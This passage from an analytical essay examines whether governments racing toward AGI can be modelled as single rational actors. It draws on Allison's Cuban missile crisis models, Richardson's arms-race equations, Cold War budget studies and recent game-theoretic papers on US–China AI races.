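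The outcome also depends on the government's procedure. If it votes on the two factual questions and treats the answers as binding, it will race, although two of its three bodies think it should not. This could happen without anyone being deceived or coerced. The case gives some support to Wendt's claim that a state can intend something its members do not.

### What restores coherence

The simplest remedy is a leader whose decision is final. The leader's ranking then becomes the government's, and the cycle disappears. Such a leader is a dictator in the sense of Arrow's theorem, though he may be an elected president who has the last word on AI. The government stays coherent as long as he keeps the same preferences and actually makes the decision.

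Bargaining can have the same effect if each body has a fixed amount of influence. Suppose each body scores the policies from 0 to 10 according to how much it wants them. The government then calculates a weighted total for each policy *x*,

V(x) = w₁S(x) + w₂E(x) + w₃R(x),

where S, E and R are the scores given by the security organ, the economic ministry and the regulator, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure their influence. It adopts the policy with the highest total.

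| | Race | Regulate | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security organ's score | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Economic ministry's score | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Regulator's score | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Total with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 6.5 |

Each policy gets a single number, so the government's ranking of policies cannot form a cycle. When the security organ has half the influence, the government ranks race first, diffuse second and regulate third. The government as a whole behaves as if it held that ranking, although none of its three bodies does.

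The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1988 that a state with bureaucratic politics can be represented as a unitary rational actor. The weighted total is one way this can be true, but it works only if the weights stay the same whichever policies are being compared. If instead the security organ decides between race and regulate, the regulator between regulate and diffuse, and the economic ministry between diffuse and race, the cycle returns. Governments often give different bodies the lead on different questions, so stable weights are a demanding condition.

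The claim that a government can be "represented" as rational is also fairly modest. *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (Achen and Snidal, 1989) defends theories that treat each state as a rational actor. Achen and Snidal admit in a footnote that they disagree about whether leaders really calculate as these theories describe, but they hold that this does not matter so long as the leaders' behaviour follows the axioms of rationality. One of those axioms forbids preference cycles, so even on this modest reading, an analyst needs some reason to think that the rival government avoids them.

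Disagreement about facts weakens the representation further. If the bodies differ about when AGI will arrive as well as about what they want, a weighted total of their expected benefits still ranks the policies consistently, but in general it can't be split into one belief about AGI and one set of goals. An analyst might predict such a government's choices quite well without being able to attribute a single belief about AGI to it.

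To resolve the discursive dilemma, the bodies need a rule that makes them revise one of their positions. They could accept what follows from their two factual judgements and race, or they could keep their decision not to race and withdraw one of the judgements, for instance by officially concluding that AGI would not be decisive. List and Pettit describe a straw-vote procedure in which a group checks each provisional result against earlier ones and, when it finds a contradiction, decides which result to give up. A cabinet office does something similar when it sends back a proposal that conflicts with last year's strategy. Such a procedure makes a government consistent, but an outsider who knows only that the procedure exists cannot tell whether the government will race.

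Some theorists think it pointless to model a state without assuming that it has one will. *How Should the State be Modeled?*, an essay in Liberty Matters, recounts the political philosopher Anthony de Jasay's case for this view. Jasay thought that treating the state as if it had a will was unrealistic but more fruitful than treating it as a machine that various people operate. In 2010 he called the more realistic alternative a "chaotic and largely unpredictable witches' cauldron". The essay replies that when rivals compete for control of the state, the rules of their competition make general patterns predictable. The invented country supports this reply. Its three bodies have no common purpose, yet anyone who knows their rankings, the order of the votes and whether they vote tactically can work out which policy will win. Jasay's approach does need much less information, though, and such information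 about a foreign government is hard to get.

### A ministry that its minister only partly controls

Treating each of the three bodies as a single decision-maker is the same simplification as treating the state as one. The economic ministry has a minister and civil servants, who may want different things. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) analyses a simple model of this situation, in which a subordinate makes a first decision and the boss can either accept it or spend time and effort changing it. The paper shows that such an agency may not have a single goal.

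Suppose, for example, that the economic ministry has to decide what share of its AI budget goes to the race for AGI. The minister wants 90 per cent, and the civil servants, who draft the budget, want 10. Changing a draft is so much trouble that the minister does it only if the change brings the share more than 50 percentage points closer to what she wants.

- If the only options are 10 and 50 per cent, the civil servants write 10, and the minister lets it stand because she would gain only 40 points.
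- If the options are 50 and 90 per cent, they write 50, and she lets it stand for the same reason.
- If the options are 10 and 90 per cent, they can write 10, but she will gain 80 points by changing it to 90, so she does.

So the ministry chooses 10 over 50, 50 over 90, and 90 over 10. These choices again form a cycle, even though there are only two sides and no vote.

If the civil servants can write any figure they like, they write 40 per cent, the lowest share that the minister will not bother to change. An analyst can predict this outcome, but only by knowing what both sides want and how much trouble it is to overrule a draft. Earlier scholars had often treated an agency as if it had one preferred policy, which David Lewis took to be a weighted average of what the president and the civil servants wanted. Jo objected that this has no theoretical foundation once one accepts that the head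 cannot fully control the agency. An average moves whenever either side changes its position, but in Jo's model the outcome often stays the same. If the civil servants wanted 60 per cent, they would get 60 whether the minister wanted 70 or 100, so a foreign analyst who expected a new minister to bring a new policy could easily be wrong.

Appointments can mislead an analyst in a similar way. Suppose the country's leader wants to spend 40 per cent of the ministry's AI budget on the race. If he appoints a minister who also wants 40, the civil servants draft a budget that spends 10, and the minister finds the difference too small to fight over. To get 40, the leader has to appoint someone who wants 90. Jo found that in the basic model, whenever the civil servants' views differ from those of the person who chooses the agency's head, and that person can choose freely, his best choice is somebody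 with somewhat different views from his own. So when a leader appoints an enthusiast for the race, it is weaker evidence than it looks that he shares the enthusiasm.

Jo's result comes from a model, so it cannot show how often real ministries behave this way. It depends mainly on officials being hard to overrule, and they may not be when a minister can easily dismiss them. Ignoring an agency's internal workings can also be reasonable when only its total output matters. Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, preferred to study individuals, but they allowed that treating an agency as a unified whole can give a powerful understanding of its cumulative performance, although it obscures internal conflicts. For example, an analyst who only wants to know how many chips a ministry will buy next year may not need to know which officials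 disagreed about the purchase.

### Three accounts of the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed launch sites being built in Cuba for Soviet nuclear missiles. President John F. Kennedy discussed the response with a group of advisers known as the ExCom, then ordered a naval blockade rather than an air strike. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles. The American political scientist Graham Allison explained these events in three different ways in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which became a standard work on how governments make foreign policy.

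Allison's Model I, the *rational actor*, treats each government as one person who lists the options and chooses the one that best serves their goals. The analyst asks which goal would make the Soviet decision sensible. Allison considered five goals and settled on the wish to correct an unfavourable nuclear balance. A Model I analyst would say that the invented country is building AGI because it wants a decisive strategic advantage.

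Model II, *organisational process*, treats a government as a collection of organisations that follow routines. Leaders can start or stop these routines but cannot easily invent new ones. Soviet crews laid out the missile sites in Cuba in their characteristic pattern, which helped American analysts recognise the sites. In Model II, the crews were building missile sites the way they always did, whereas a Model I analyst might look for a purpose behind the pattern, such as a wish to be discovered. In the invented country, an economic ministry that received an order to race might relabel its old industrial subsidies.

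Model III, *governmental politics*, is Allison's version of bureaucratic politics. He stressed that the officials who bargain have unequal power and may produce an outcome none of them intended. He summed up one part of the model as "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that officials' opinions follow from the offices they hold. The votes in the invented country fit this model fairly well.

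In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) praised Allison's book for making scholars state their assumptions and compare rival explanations, but criticised all three of its models. They distinguished the number of decision-makers from whether those decision-makers share a goal. Officials who want the same thing can still fail to coordinate because each sees a different part of the problem. An outsider who sees two ministries get in each other's way may therefore be seeing poor communication rather than factions.

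In "Rethinking Allison's Models" (1992), Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond argued that Graham Allison's Model I, which treats a government as a single rational actor, was too simple to be a fair test of that idea. Allison's rational government tends to have one goal, makes a decision at one moment and is never uncertain. But a unified government could have several goals at once, as people do. When Soviet leaders sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, they may have cared mainly about the nuclear balance and also wanted to help defend Cuba.

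Model I also leaves out the other side's reactions. Bendor and Hammond illustrated this with a game in which the American government can inspect Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviet government can install missiles or not. The Soviet side prefers to install missiles only if inspection is casual, and the American side prefers to take the trouble of inspecting closely only if there are missiles. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so each side does best to choose unpredictably. With the payoffs that Bendor and Hammond gave the American side, the Soviet side installs missiles with a probability of three-fifths in the only equilibrium. Even a unified government can therefore have good reason to be unpredictable, so erratic behaviour is weak evidence of factions.

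Their objection to Model II was that simple routines need not produce simple behaviour. They gave the example of an organisation that bases each decision on the previous one by the rule

next value = 3.7 × current value × (1 − current value).

If the economic ministry used this rule to set AGI's share of its budget, starting at 40 per cent, the share over the next three years would be about 89, 37 and 86 per cent. A foreign analyst would probably suspect a power struggle, though the ministry would be following one fixed rule. The example shows that an analyst cannot infer the number of decision-makers from how regular the decisions look. Bendor and Hammond did not claim that any real agency works like this.

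They added that an organisation can be more capable than the people in it. When the US Navy developed the Polaris missile, it deliberately had several teams work independently on a key component. If each of *n* teams succeeds with probability *p*, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so four teams that each have a 30 per cent chance give the organisation a 76 per cent chance. If the security organ in the invented country paid four laboratories to compete, an observer might mistake the planned rivalry for a sign that nobody was in charge.

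### Whether the president simply decides

Model III drew the most criticism. Stephen Krasner argued in 1972 that the American president chooses the heads of the large bureaucracies, so they share his values more than a random group of candidates would. Krasner added that even when the president pays no attention to an issue, officials know that crossing him may be dangerous. Robert Art argued in 1973 that senior officials often agree from the start. When the United States intervened in Korea and the Dominican Republic, the main participants all came to accept the need for force. Art thought that when officials are divided, the president is freer to do what he wants, because he can choose his allies among them.

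Bendor and Hammond largely agreed, and they used Allison's own evidence against him. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who failed to persuade Kennedy to approve an air strike, left with no doubt that the president would decide. Kennedy's brother Robert recalled that the decision was "up to one single man". By Allison's account, Kennedy and his closest associates liked the blockade best, whereas Model III implies that the ExCom should have produced a compromise nobody had intended. The secretary of defense also started out more dovish than many of the officers under him, which does not fit the idea that officials' opinions follow from their offices.

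They thought that Allison had confused disagreement about goals with disagreement about facts. The members of the ExCom argued fiercely about what to do, but they may have wanted the same outcome and differed over what an air strike would achieve. The invented country's bodies are in this position when they all accept the rule about when to race and differ only over whether AGI is near and decisive. New evidence could bring them together, but not if the regulator opposed a race whatever the facts. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, since an official whose goals differ from the president's has good reason to pretend that he is only arguing about means.

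These criticisms are convincing about the ExCom, but the missile crisis was unusually favourable to presidential control because Kennedy gave it almost all his attention for nearly two weeks. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Wilfrid Kohl, who compared several models of how presidents and their subordinates interact. He found that bureaucratic politics flourished mostly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it. A president may well give his full attention to a decision to go to war over AI, but he is unlikely to do so for every chip licence and research grant, and those small decisions make up most of a build-up that lasts for years.

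A president may also have to bargain with officials he could dismiss, because American agencies cultivate support in Congress, and an official who loses an argument inside the administration can take it to those supporters. Bendor and Hammond therefore treated a president's control over his own administration as variable. He has to bargain mainly when most outside political actors oppose him and he has no support to counter them. Krasner and Art showed that bargaining is less common than Allison had made it seem, but not that presidents always get their way.

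### What hierarchy cannot fix

Even a leader who always has the last word depends on his subordinates to tell him what is happening. When Kennedy asked whether an air strike would destroy all the missiles in Cuba, the commander of the air force's Tactical Air Command told him that nobody could guarantee it. That answer seems to have been a major reason he decided against a strike. He made the decision alone, but he relied on a judgement he could not easily check. If the security organ in the invented country is the only body that can estimate how close a rival is to AGI, it may get the race it wants without winning any argument about policy.

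Subordinates also affect which options reach the leader. The shape of a hierarchy determines who compares which options, and Hammond argued in other work that it can change policy much as the order of votes can. Suppose the invented country's leader ranks diffuse first, race second and regulate third. If a deputy has already compared diffuse with regulate and dropped diffuse, the leader sees only race and regulate. He chooses race, though he would have chosen diffuse if offered it. A foreign analyst would correctly report that the leader personally decided to race, but would be wrong to conclude that racing was his first choice.

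A leader can partly protect himself against officials who know more than he does by consulting people outside the usual channels, asking for more options and studying a problem until he knows enough to question his experts. But he has to suspect that something is missing first. Bendor and Hammond observed that such officials have the most influence when the president does not realise how little he knows. They would be foolish to bargain with him openly, since that would alert him. A lack of visible quarrels is therefore poor evidence that a government is united.

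People do not always carry out an order as the leader intended. Bendor and Hammond point out that routines make large operations possible, since Kennedy could not have blockaded Cuba if the navy had first had to invent the procedures. But a leader cannot supervise every crew following a routine. At the height of the crisis, an American U-2 spy plane flew into Soviet airspace by mistake. Kennedy reportedly remarked, "There is always some son-of-a-bitch who doesn't get the word." Khrushchev wrote to him the next day that the Soviet side could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

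## Arms-race models with one decision-maker per side and with several

Most mathematical models of arms races leave out subordinates whom a leader cannot fully supervise, such as Kennedy's pilots. They represent each side as a single quantity, such as a military budget, or as a single player who chooses between two moves. The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson devised the best-known model that uses budgets.

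### Richardson's equations

Let x be one side's yearly military spending and y its rival's. Richardson assumed that they change according to

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

In the first equation, dx/dt is the speed at which the first side's spending rises or falls. Three terms add up to it:

- *ky* is the reaction to the rival. The more the rival spends, the faster the first side's spending grows, and k measures how strong this effect is.
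- *−ax* is the drag of cost. The more the first side already spends, the more taxpayers and other ministries resist, and a measures how strong this resistance is.
- *g* is a constant push that does not depend on what either side currently spends. Richardson thought of it mainly as grievances and ambitions, but it also takes in shipyards that want orders and officers who want commands.

In the second equation, l, b and h play the same parts for the rival.

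Spending stops changing when the three terms cancel. If the two sides are identical, this happens when each spends g/(a − k), provided a is larger than k. If k is larger than a, reaction outweighs drag and both budgets grow without limit. If the rival disarms completely and stays disarmed, the reaction term vanishes and the first side's spending settles at g/a.

Three pairs of identical rivals show what this implies.

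| | Reaction k | Drag a | Push g | Each side settles at | One side's level if the other disarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pair B | 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Pair C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |

All three pairs end up spending 2. But half of a country's spending in pair A is a reaction to its rival's arms, whereas a country in pair B would spend nearly as much without a rival. An arms race requires some reaction to the other side, so pair B barely qualifies.

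Pair B reaches 2 sooner than pair A, but an observer can tell pairs apart by their speed only if he knows how strong the drag is. Pair C has a weaker drag, and if pairs A and C both start from zero, their budgets follow exactly the same curve. When two sides grow in step, an observer can work out g and the difference between a and k from their budgets, but not k itself. Identical build-ups can therefore come from reaction to a rival or from pressures at home.

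The coefficients k and g describe how a country's spending behaves, not how many people decide on it. A unified state watching its enemy could have a large k, but so could a divided government whose generals won every budget dispute by pointing to the rival's latest ships. Similarly, a large g doesn't have to come from a country full of lobbies, because a dictator set on conquest would arm regardless of what his neighbours did.

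Richardson wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so his model doesn't include a plan for either side. In *Econometrics and Arms Races*, Rattinger (1976) reviewed later work and called this a black-box approach to the internal structure of the opponents. He listed a series of studies from the 1950s and 1960s that instead treated each side's policy as a deliberate strategy derived from goals, but these studies still assumed only one planner per side. Hudson (2005) found the same habit, sometimes called "black-boxing" the state, in most theoretical work on international relations.

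Richardson's own test shows how much a model can leave out when it treats each side as a black box. He used the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and of Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other from 1909 to 1913. For simplicity, he assumed that both alliances had the same k and the same a, and he added the two equations together. The combined equation predicts a straight line when the yearly increase in total spending is plotted against the total. The four increases fit a line almost exactly. But the slope of that line is k − a, so it cannot show how much of the growth was reaction. Four budgets that each grew through domestic pressure could have produced a similar line. Each side also consisted of two governments with separate treasuries and partly different enemies.

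### Tests on Cold War budgets

Researchers had longer series of budgets from the Cold War, and from the 1970s they tried to separate reaction to a rival's spending from what they called bureaucratic momentum. This is the tendency of a budget to grow from its previous level, because agencies ask for somewhat more each year and legislators usually trim the request without reconsidering the whole budget.

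Rattinger (1975), in *Armaments, Detente, and Bureaucracy*, examined the European members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact from 1950 onwards. He first estimated how each country's spending would normally grow through momentum, then treated departures from that path as possible reactions to the other alliance. Momentum accounted for most of the spending, and reaction for much less. However, estimating momentum first favours it as an explanation. If NATO had raised its budgets by a steady 3 per cent a year because the Warsaw Pact was doing the same, the method would have counted nearly all of the increase as normal growth.

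Ostrom (1977), in *Evaluating Alternative Foreign Policy Decision-Making Models*, compared the two explanations of American defence spending. One model was of Richardson's type. The other came from budget research by Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky, in which agencies and Congress follow simple rules of thumb based on the previous year's figures. Ostrom used each model to forecast the defence budget for 1954 to 1973. Neither was clearly better, and a year later he published a model that combined them.

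In 1981 Stephen Majeski and David Jones applied a stricter test to several pairs of rivals, including the two superpowers. They forecast each country's military spending from its own past spending, then checked whether adding its rival's past spending improved the forecast. In most pairs it helped little or not at all. The same year Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward compared arms-race models with domestic explanations of military spending in the United States, the Soviet Union and China. The domestic explanations did better. They included wars and elections in the American case and changes of leadership in the Soviet one.

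These results suggest that American and Soviet budgets resembled pair B more than pair A, but there are several reasons for caution.

The data series were short, and Rattinger pointed out that with six yearly observations and four explanatory variables, a model has to account for more than 99 per cent of the variation before its fit is statistically significant at the usual level. Rival budgets also tend to rise along with each other and with their own past values, so a model can fit the data very well without showing which variable was responsible. He mentioned a 1971 study of the Middle East that had this problem. He thought researchers often had to apply "almost ridiculously oversimplified models" to unreliable data.

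Standard methods can also exaggerate momentum. Suppose that a fraction c of one year's spending carries over to the next, and that a fraction r of each outside shock also persists. Rattinger gave a formula for what the usual estimate of c converges to, even with endless data:

(c + r) / (1 + cr).

If both fractions are 0.5, the estimate is 0.8. A statistician would then report strong bureaucratic inertia when part of the effect came from a lasting outside shock, such as a long war or a sustained Soviet missile programme. In very short series the estimate can be too low, so the direction of the total error is hard to know.

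Budgets may also be the wrong thing to measure. Ward argued in 1984 that governments respond to the rival's stock of weapons rather than to its spending in a given year, and when he included stocks he found clearer signs that the superpowers reacted to each other. Soviet budgets were also secret, so American officials could react only to estimates, and in 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of what Soviet defence cost in roubles. A study that uses the corrected figures therefore measures a Soviet build-up that American officials had not seen at the time.

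John Williams and Michael McGinnis raised a more basic objection in 1988. They argued that a competent government forecasts its rival's budget and responds in advance, so only surprises should cause a visible reaction. The rival's past spending may therefore add nothing to a forecast of the government's own spending, even though the two governments watch each other constantly. Williams and McGinnis found American and Soviet data consistent with this. Their objection weakens the case for momentum, but it also makes the arms-race explanation harder to refute, because both a strong reaction and the absence of a reaction now fit it.

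They did not think their result required a single planner. In a 2001 book they argued that competing domestic coalitions, each looking for information about the rival that would help its case, can together make a government respond much as one rational actor would. This resembles Achen's argument that a state with bureaucratic politics can be represented as a unitary actor. If they are right, even perfect budget data could show a well-coordinated response but not how many people had to agree on it.

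The disarmament test in the table would be more informative, and something close to it has happened twice. American military spending fell after the Vietnam War, while the Soviet build-up continued. Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". The continued build-up looks like a small k, but Soviet leaders were also arming against China and may have been catching up with an American lead that the cuts had not removed.

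After 1991 Russian military spending collapsed, and American spending fell by about a third in real terms between the late 1980s and the late 1990s. In the model, that is a fall from 2 to roughly 1.3, which lies between the values for pair A and pair B. The United States still had other possible enemies and a budget deficit to reduce, so one cannot read the coefficients directly from this fall. But it suggests that both simple explanations are wrong, and that a large part of American spending, though less than half, depended on the Soviet Union.

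### The missile-defence decision of 1967

In a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, argued that a large defence against Soviet missiles would be futile because the Soviet Union would respond by building more missiles. "It is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race," he said. At the end of the speech he announced that the United States would build a small missile defence against China.

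A reader of Richardson would look for the cause in the missile defence that the Soviet government had begun to build around Moscow. Someone who treats the United States as one rational actor would look for it in China's hydrogen bomb test that June. Morton Halperin, who worked under McNamara in the Pentagon at the time, gave a different account in 1972.

According to Halperin, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted a large missile defence system against the Soviet Union, and influential senators supported them. McNamara wanted no system. President Lyndon Johnson did not want to break with either side, and he expected the Republicans to accuse him in the 1968 election of leaving the country undefended. He tried to avoid the choice by negotiating limits with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, would not agree to talks on missile defence when they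 met at Glassboro in June 1967. Johnson then approved a small system. The Chiefs could regard it as a first step towards the large one, and McNamara could describe it as a defence against China and argue against extending it.

Halperin's account explains why a speech against missile defence ended by announcing one, and why the stated purpose of defending against China was a poor guide to the programme's future. In 1969 Richard Nixon's administration redirected the programme mainly to defending American missile bases against a Soviet attack. A Soviet analyst who had taken defence against China as the settled aim of the United States would have been wrong within two years. An analyst who had dismissed that aim as a lie to hide an anti-Soviet plan would also have been wrong, because Washington was not united behind a single plan.

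The account is limited because Halperin was a participant who had worked for one of the parties to the dispute, and because a single puzzling decision is not a fair sample of American weapons policy. He also does not show that Soviet actions were irrelevant. The defence around Moscow gave the Chiefs and the senators their best argument, and Kosygin's refusal left Johnson without a way to avoid the decision. The statistical tests try to separate reaction to a rival from pressure at home, but the two worked together here because Soviet actions changed who was winning the argument at home.

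Richardson's equations keep k constant, but a country's k can change when influence shifts among its decision-makers. Suppose that a country's generals favor a k of 1.2, its finance ministry favors 0.1, and each has half the influence. The country's k is then 0.65. If a is 1, g is 0.7, and the rival is identical, both countries' spending settles at 2. Now suppose that a frightening new weapon on each side gives both countries' generals nine-tenths of the influence. Each country's k rises to 1.09, which is larger than a, so spending no longer settles, even though no individual's preferences have changed. An analyst who had measured k carefully during the calm period would have wrongly predicted a stable balance.

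### Restraint when the rival may be divided

Game theory deals with choices rather than budgets. In a simple game, each of two governments chooses whether to race or show restraint. The first government values the outcomes as follows.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Own side restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Own side races | 3 | 2 |

In a *stag hunt*, or *trust dilemma*, the best outcome for each side is mutual restraint. Racing against a restrained rival brings an advantage but costs money and adds danger, and being the only one to hold back is worst. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

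Let p be the probability that the rival races. Restraint is then worth 4(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, which equals 3 − p. Restraint is better if 4 − 4p > 3 − p, which means p is below one third. A government that wants peace should therefore race if it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival will.

When the rival is a unitary actor, p expresses doubt about one mind, such as whether a dictator is ambitious or merely afraid. When the rival is divided, p can be the chance that a faction that wants to race will prevail over one that doesn't. The sum comes out the same either way. But the outcome of a factional struggle can depend on what the first government does, so p may take one value if it restrains itself, p₀, and another if it races, p₁. Restraint is then better if

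p₀ < (1 + p₁) / 4.

| Chance that the rival races if one's own side restrains | Chance if one's own side races | Value of restraint | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

In the first two rows, the rival's racing faction has a 40 per cent chance of prevailing if its neighbour shows restraint. If nothing can change that chance, racing is better. If racing would double it by proving the faction's warnings right, restraint is better, even though p₀ is above one third. In the last two rows, racing lowers the faction's chance. The faction argues that the neighbour is weak and a race would be easy to win, and a build-up discredits this argument. Racing is therefore better even though p₀ is below one third.

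The American political scientist Charles Glaser made the underlying argument in a 1992 article in *World Politics*. In the long debate over whether military build-ups deter or provoke a rival, scholars had mostly treated the rival as a single mind that draws conclusions about the arming state's intentions. Glaser added that a build-up also affects the balance between the rival's hard-liners and its moderates. In his account, firmness can help the hard-liners, but it can also show that their policy is costly and will fail. Which effect occurs depends on what the factions disagree about, so an analyst who knows only that factions exist cannot say whether p₁ is larger than p₀.

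A unified rival can also respond to the first government's choice. Suppose the rival is a single decision-maker with the payoffs in the game, and sees the first government's choice before making its own. It will answer restraint with restraint, because 4 is more than 3, and racing with racing, because 2 is more than 0. For this rival p₀ is 0 and p₁ is 1, so restraint is clearly the better choice for the first government. A rival's response to a build-up is therefore no evidence that it has factions. Factions matter because a build-up this year can change who holds office in the rival state for years afterwards, and because some factions may want to race whatever anyone else does.

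### What recent papers on AI races assume

Much recent writing about AI uses games of this kind, usually with one player for the United States and one for China. The main dispute is over the payoffs. In any trust dilemma, the highest value of p at which restraint is at least as good as racing depends on two differences. The first is how much better mutual restraint is than racing alone, and the second is how much better mutual racing is than restraining alone. The limit is the first difference divided by the sum of both.

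Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, modeled a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a trust dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth far more than any other outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, started from the prisoner's dilemma that they attributed to advocates of racing. They lowered the value of a mutual race because of its catastrophic risks, and of racing alone because the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage. They raised the value of mutual restraint because cooperation brings further benefits.

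| Game | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Restraint pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game above | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8/9 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, first version | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, final version | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so the limits in the last column should not be taken as measurements. The limits do show why the state's unity matters for the argument. Both papers conclude that racing is unwise, but in a trust dilemma this conclusion still depends on p, which depends on who decides in the rival country.

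Katzke and Futerman model states as rational, well-informed agents that put their own survival first, and they say that they assume this without arguing for it. Advocates of racing make the same assumption, and Katzke and Futerman try to show that the advocates' conclusion does not follow even then. This is a fair reply to those advocates, but it does not establish what real governments will do.

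One of the paper's arguments is also hard to reconcile with treating each state as a single player. Katzke and Futerman warn that ASI would give whoever controls it, perhaps one company, one project leader or one part of the security establishment, a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. They count this as a cost of winning, because it could end liberal democracy, but it may be a benefit to the people who expect to be in control. If those people have enough influence over the decision, the state may race even though its own payoffs favour restraint. Modelling several decision-makers per state therefore strengthens Katzke and Futerman's warning about concentrated power but weakens their hope that rational states will cooperate.

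Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call their players "Agent A" and "Agent B". They say that an actor races if the goal of reaching AGI first is the main thing driving its actions on AI. This definition is clear for a person or a firm, but applying it to a country requires attributing unified goals to that country. If a defence ministry wants to reach AGI first while most companies only want customers, analysts must decide whose actions count as the country's before they can say whether it is racing.

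They come close to Glaser's point when they argue that a state's rival is much less likely to race if the state refrains, because a rival that sees it racing will conclude that it has to race too. In 2025 they also argued that no race to AGI was yet under way, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released many leading models openly. If so, p₀ was low, and a government that raced might create the danger it feared. But their argument treats the rival as a single decision-maker whose beliefs change, so it leaves out the possibility that a build-up changes nobody's mind and only helps those inside the rival state who already wanted to race.

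In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterrence instead of mutual trust. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that threatens to give its owner dominance, by methods from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no state would dare attempt such a project. They explain state behaviour by the need for security in a world without a central authority, so each state again has one overriding purpose.

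Sabotage would not depend on that assumption, since a damaged data centre stops working whoever ordered the project. Deterrence depends on it to some extent, because someone has to respond to the threat by stopping. Hendrycks and colleagues write that powerful corporations are financing several projects that aim at superintelligence. A threat addressed to Washington would deter such a project only if officials there could and would restrain the company, or if the company feared the attack. Nuclear deterrence raises this difficulty less often, since governments own the missiles.

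*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed of these models. Two states choose whether to race towards ASI or pause. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of the system, which would be a catastrophe for everyone. A state that pauses may still develop ASI first, and if it does, it does so safely. The model expresses the harm from a catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

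When the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology (Δ = 0, W = 1 and σ = 0.1), the model's formulas give two thresholds for C. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause once C exceeds about 1.6, but if its rival races, only once C exceeds about 8.9. Both states therefore race when C is below 1.6 and pause when it is above 8.9. Between these values, they face a trust dilemma, in which each should do what it expects the other to do. If C is 5, for example, the same formulas imply that pausing is better as long as the chance that the rival races is below about 80 per cent.

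Roussel and colleagues list the assumption that states are unified among their model's limitations. They "treat nations themselves as rational actors", but they note that real policy results from many people playing their own games within each country. Their example is an American president's party, whose interest in the next election may conflict with the country's long-term interest. They leave such nested games to later work.

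Treating each state as one decision-maker affects how the paper applies the model. The model depends on how costly each state believes a catastrophe would be (C), and the paper argues that this perceived cost is rising. Its evidence includes open letters from researchers, polls of Americans, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the founding of government AI safety institutes. These reflect the beliefs of different people. A poll in which 61 per cent of Americans see AI as a threat to humanity is evidence about C only to the extent that decision-makers share the worry or fear the voters. Biden's order lasted until January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked it on his first day in office. That reversal followed a change of decision-maker rather than new information about the cost of a catastrophe.

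The opposing side makes the same kind of inference. Roussel and colleagues cite an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which argued that a pause would give China an enormous advantage. It cited a plan by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, to invest more than $53 billion as the company works toward superintelligence. A company's investment plan is some evidence about what will happen in China, but it raises the estimate of p only if firms would keep racing whatever the Chinese government chose, or if the government has also chosen to race.

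In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) use a diagram of causes and effects instead of a game. A "focus nation" and its adversary each try to expand their own AI capacity and damage the other's. As in Richardson's model, the adversary's power pushes the nation to build, but the restraint comes from shortages of electricity, water, chips and skilled workers instead of cost. The diagram treats the two nations symmetrically, each as a single decision-maker. Clancy and Naugle acknowledge that markets have driven most AI development so far, but they assume that strategic competition between nations will follow as AI becomes an instrument of national power. They have not yet turned the diagram into a simulation, so it makes no testable numerical predictions.

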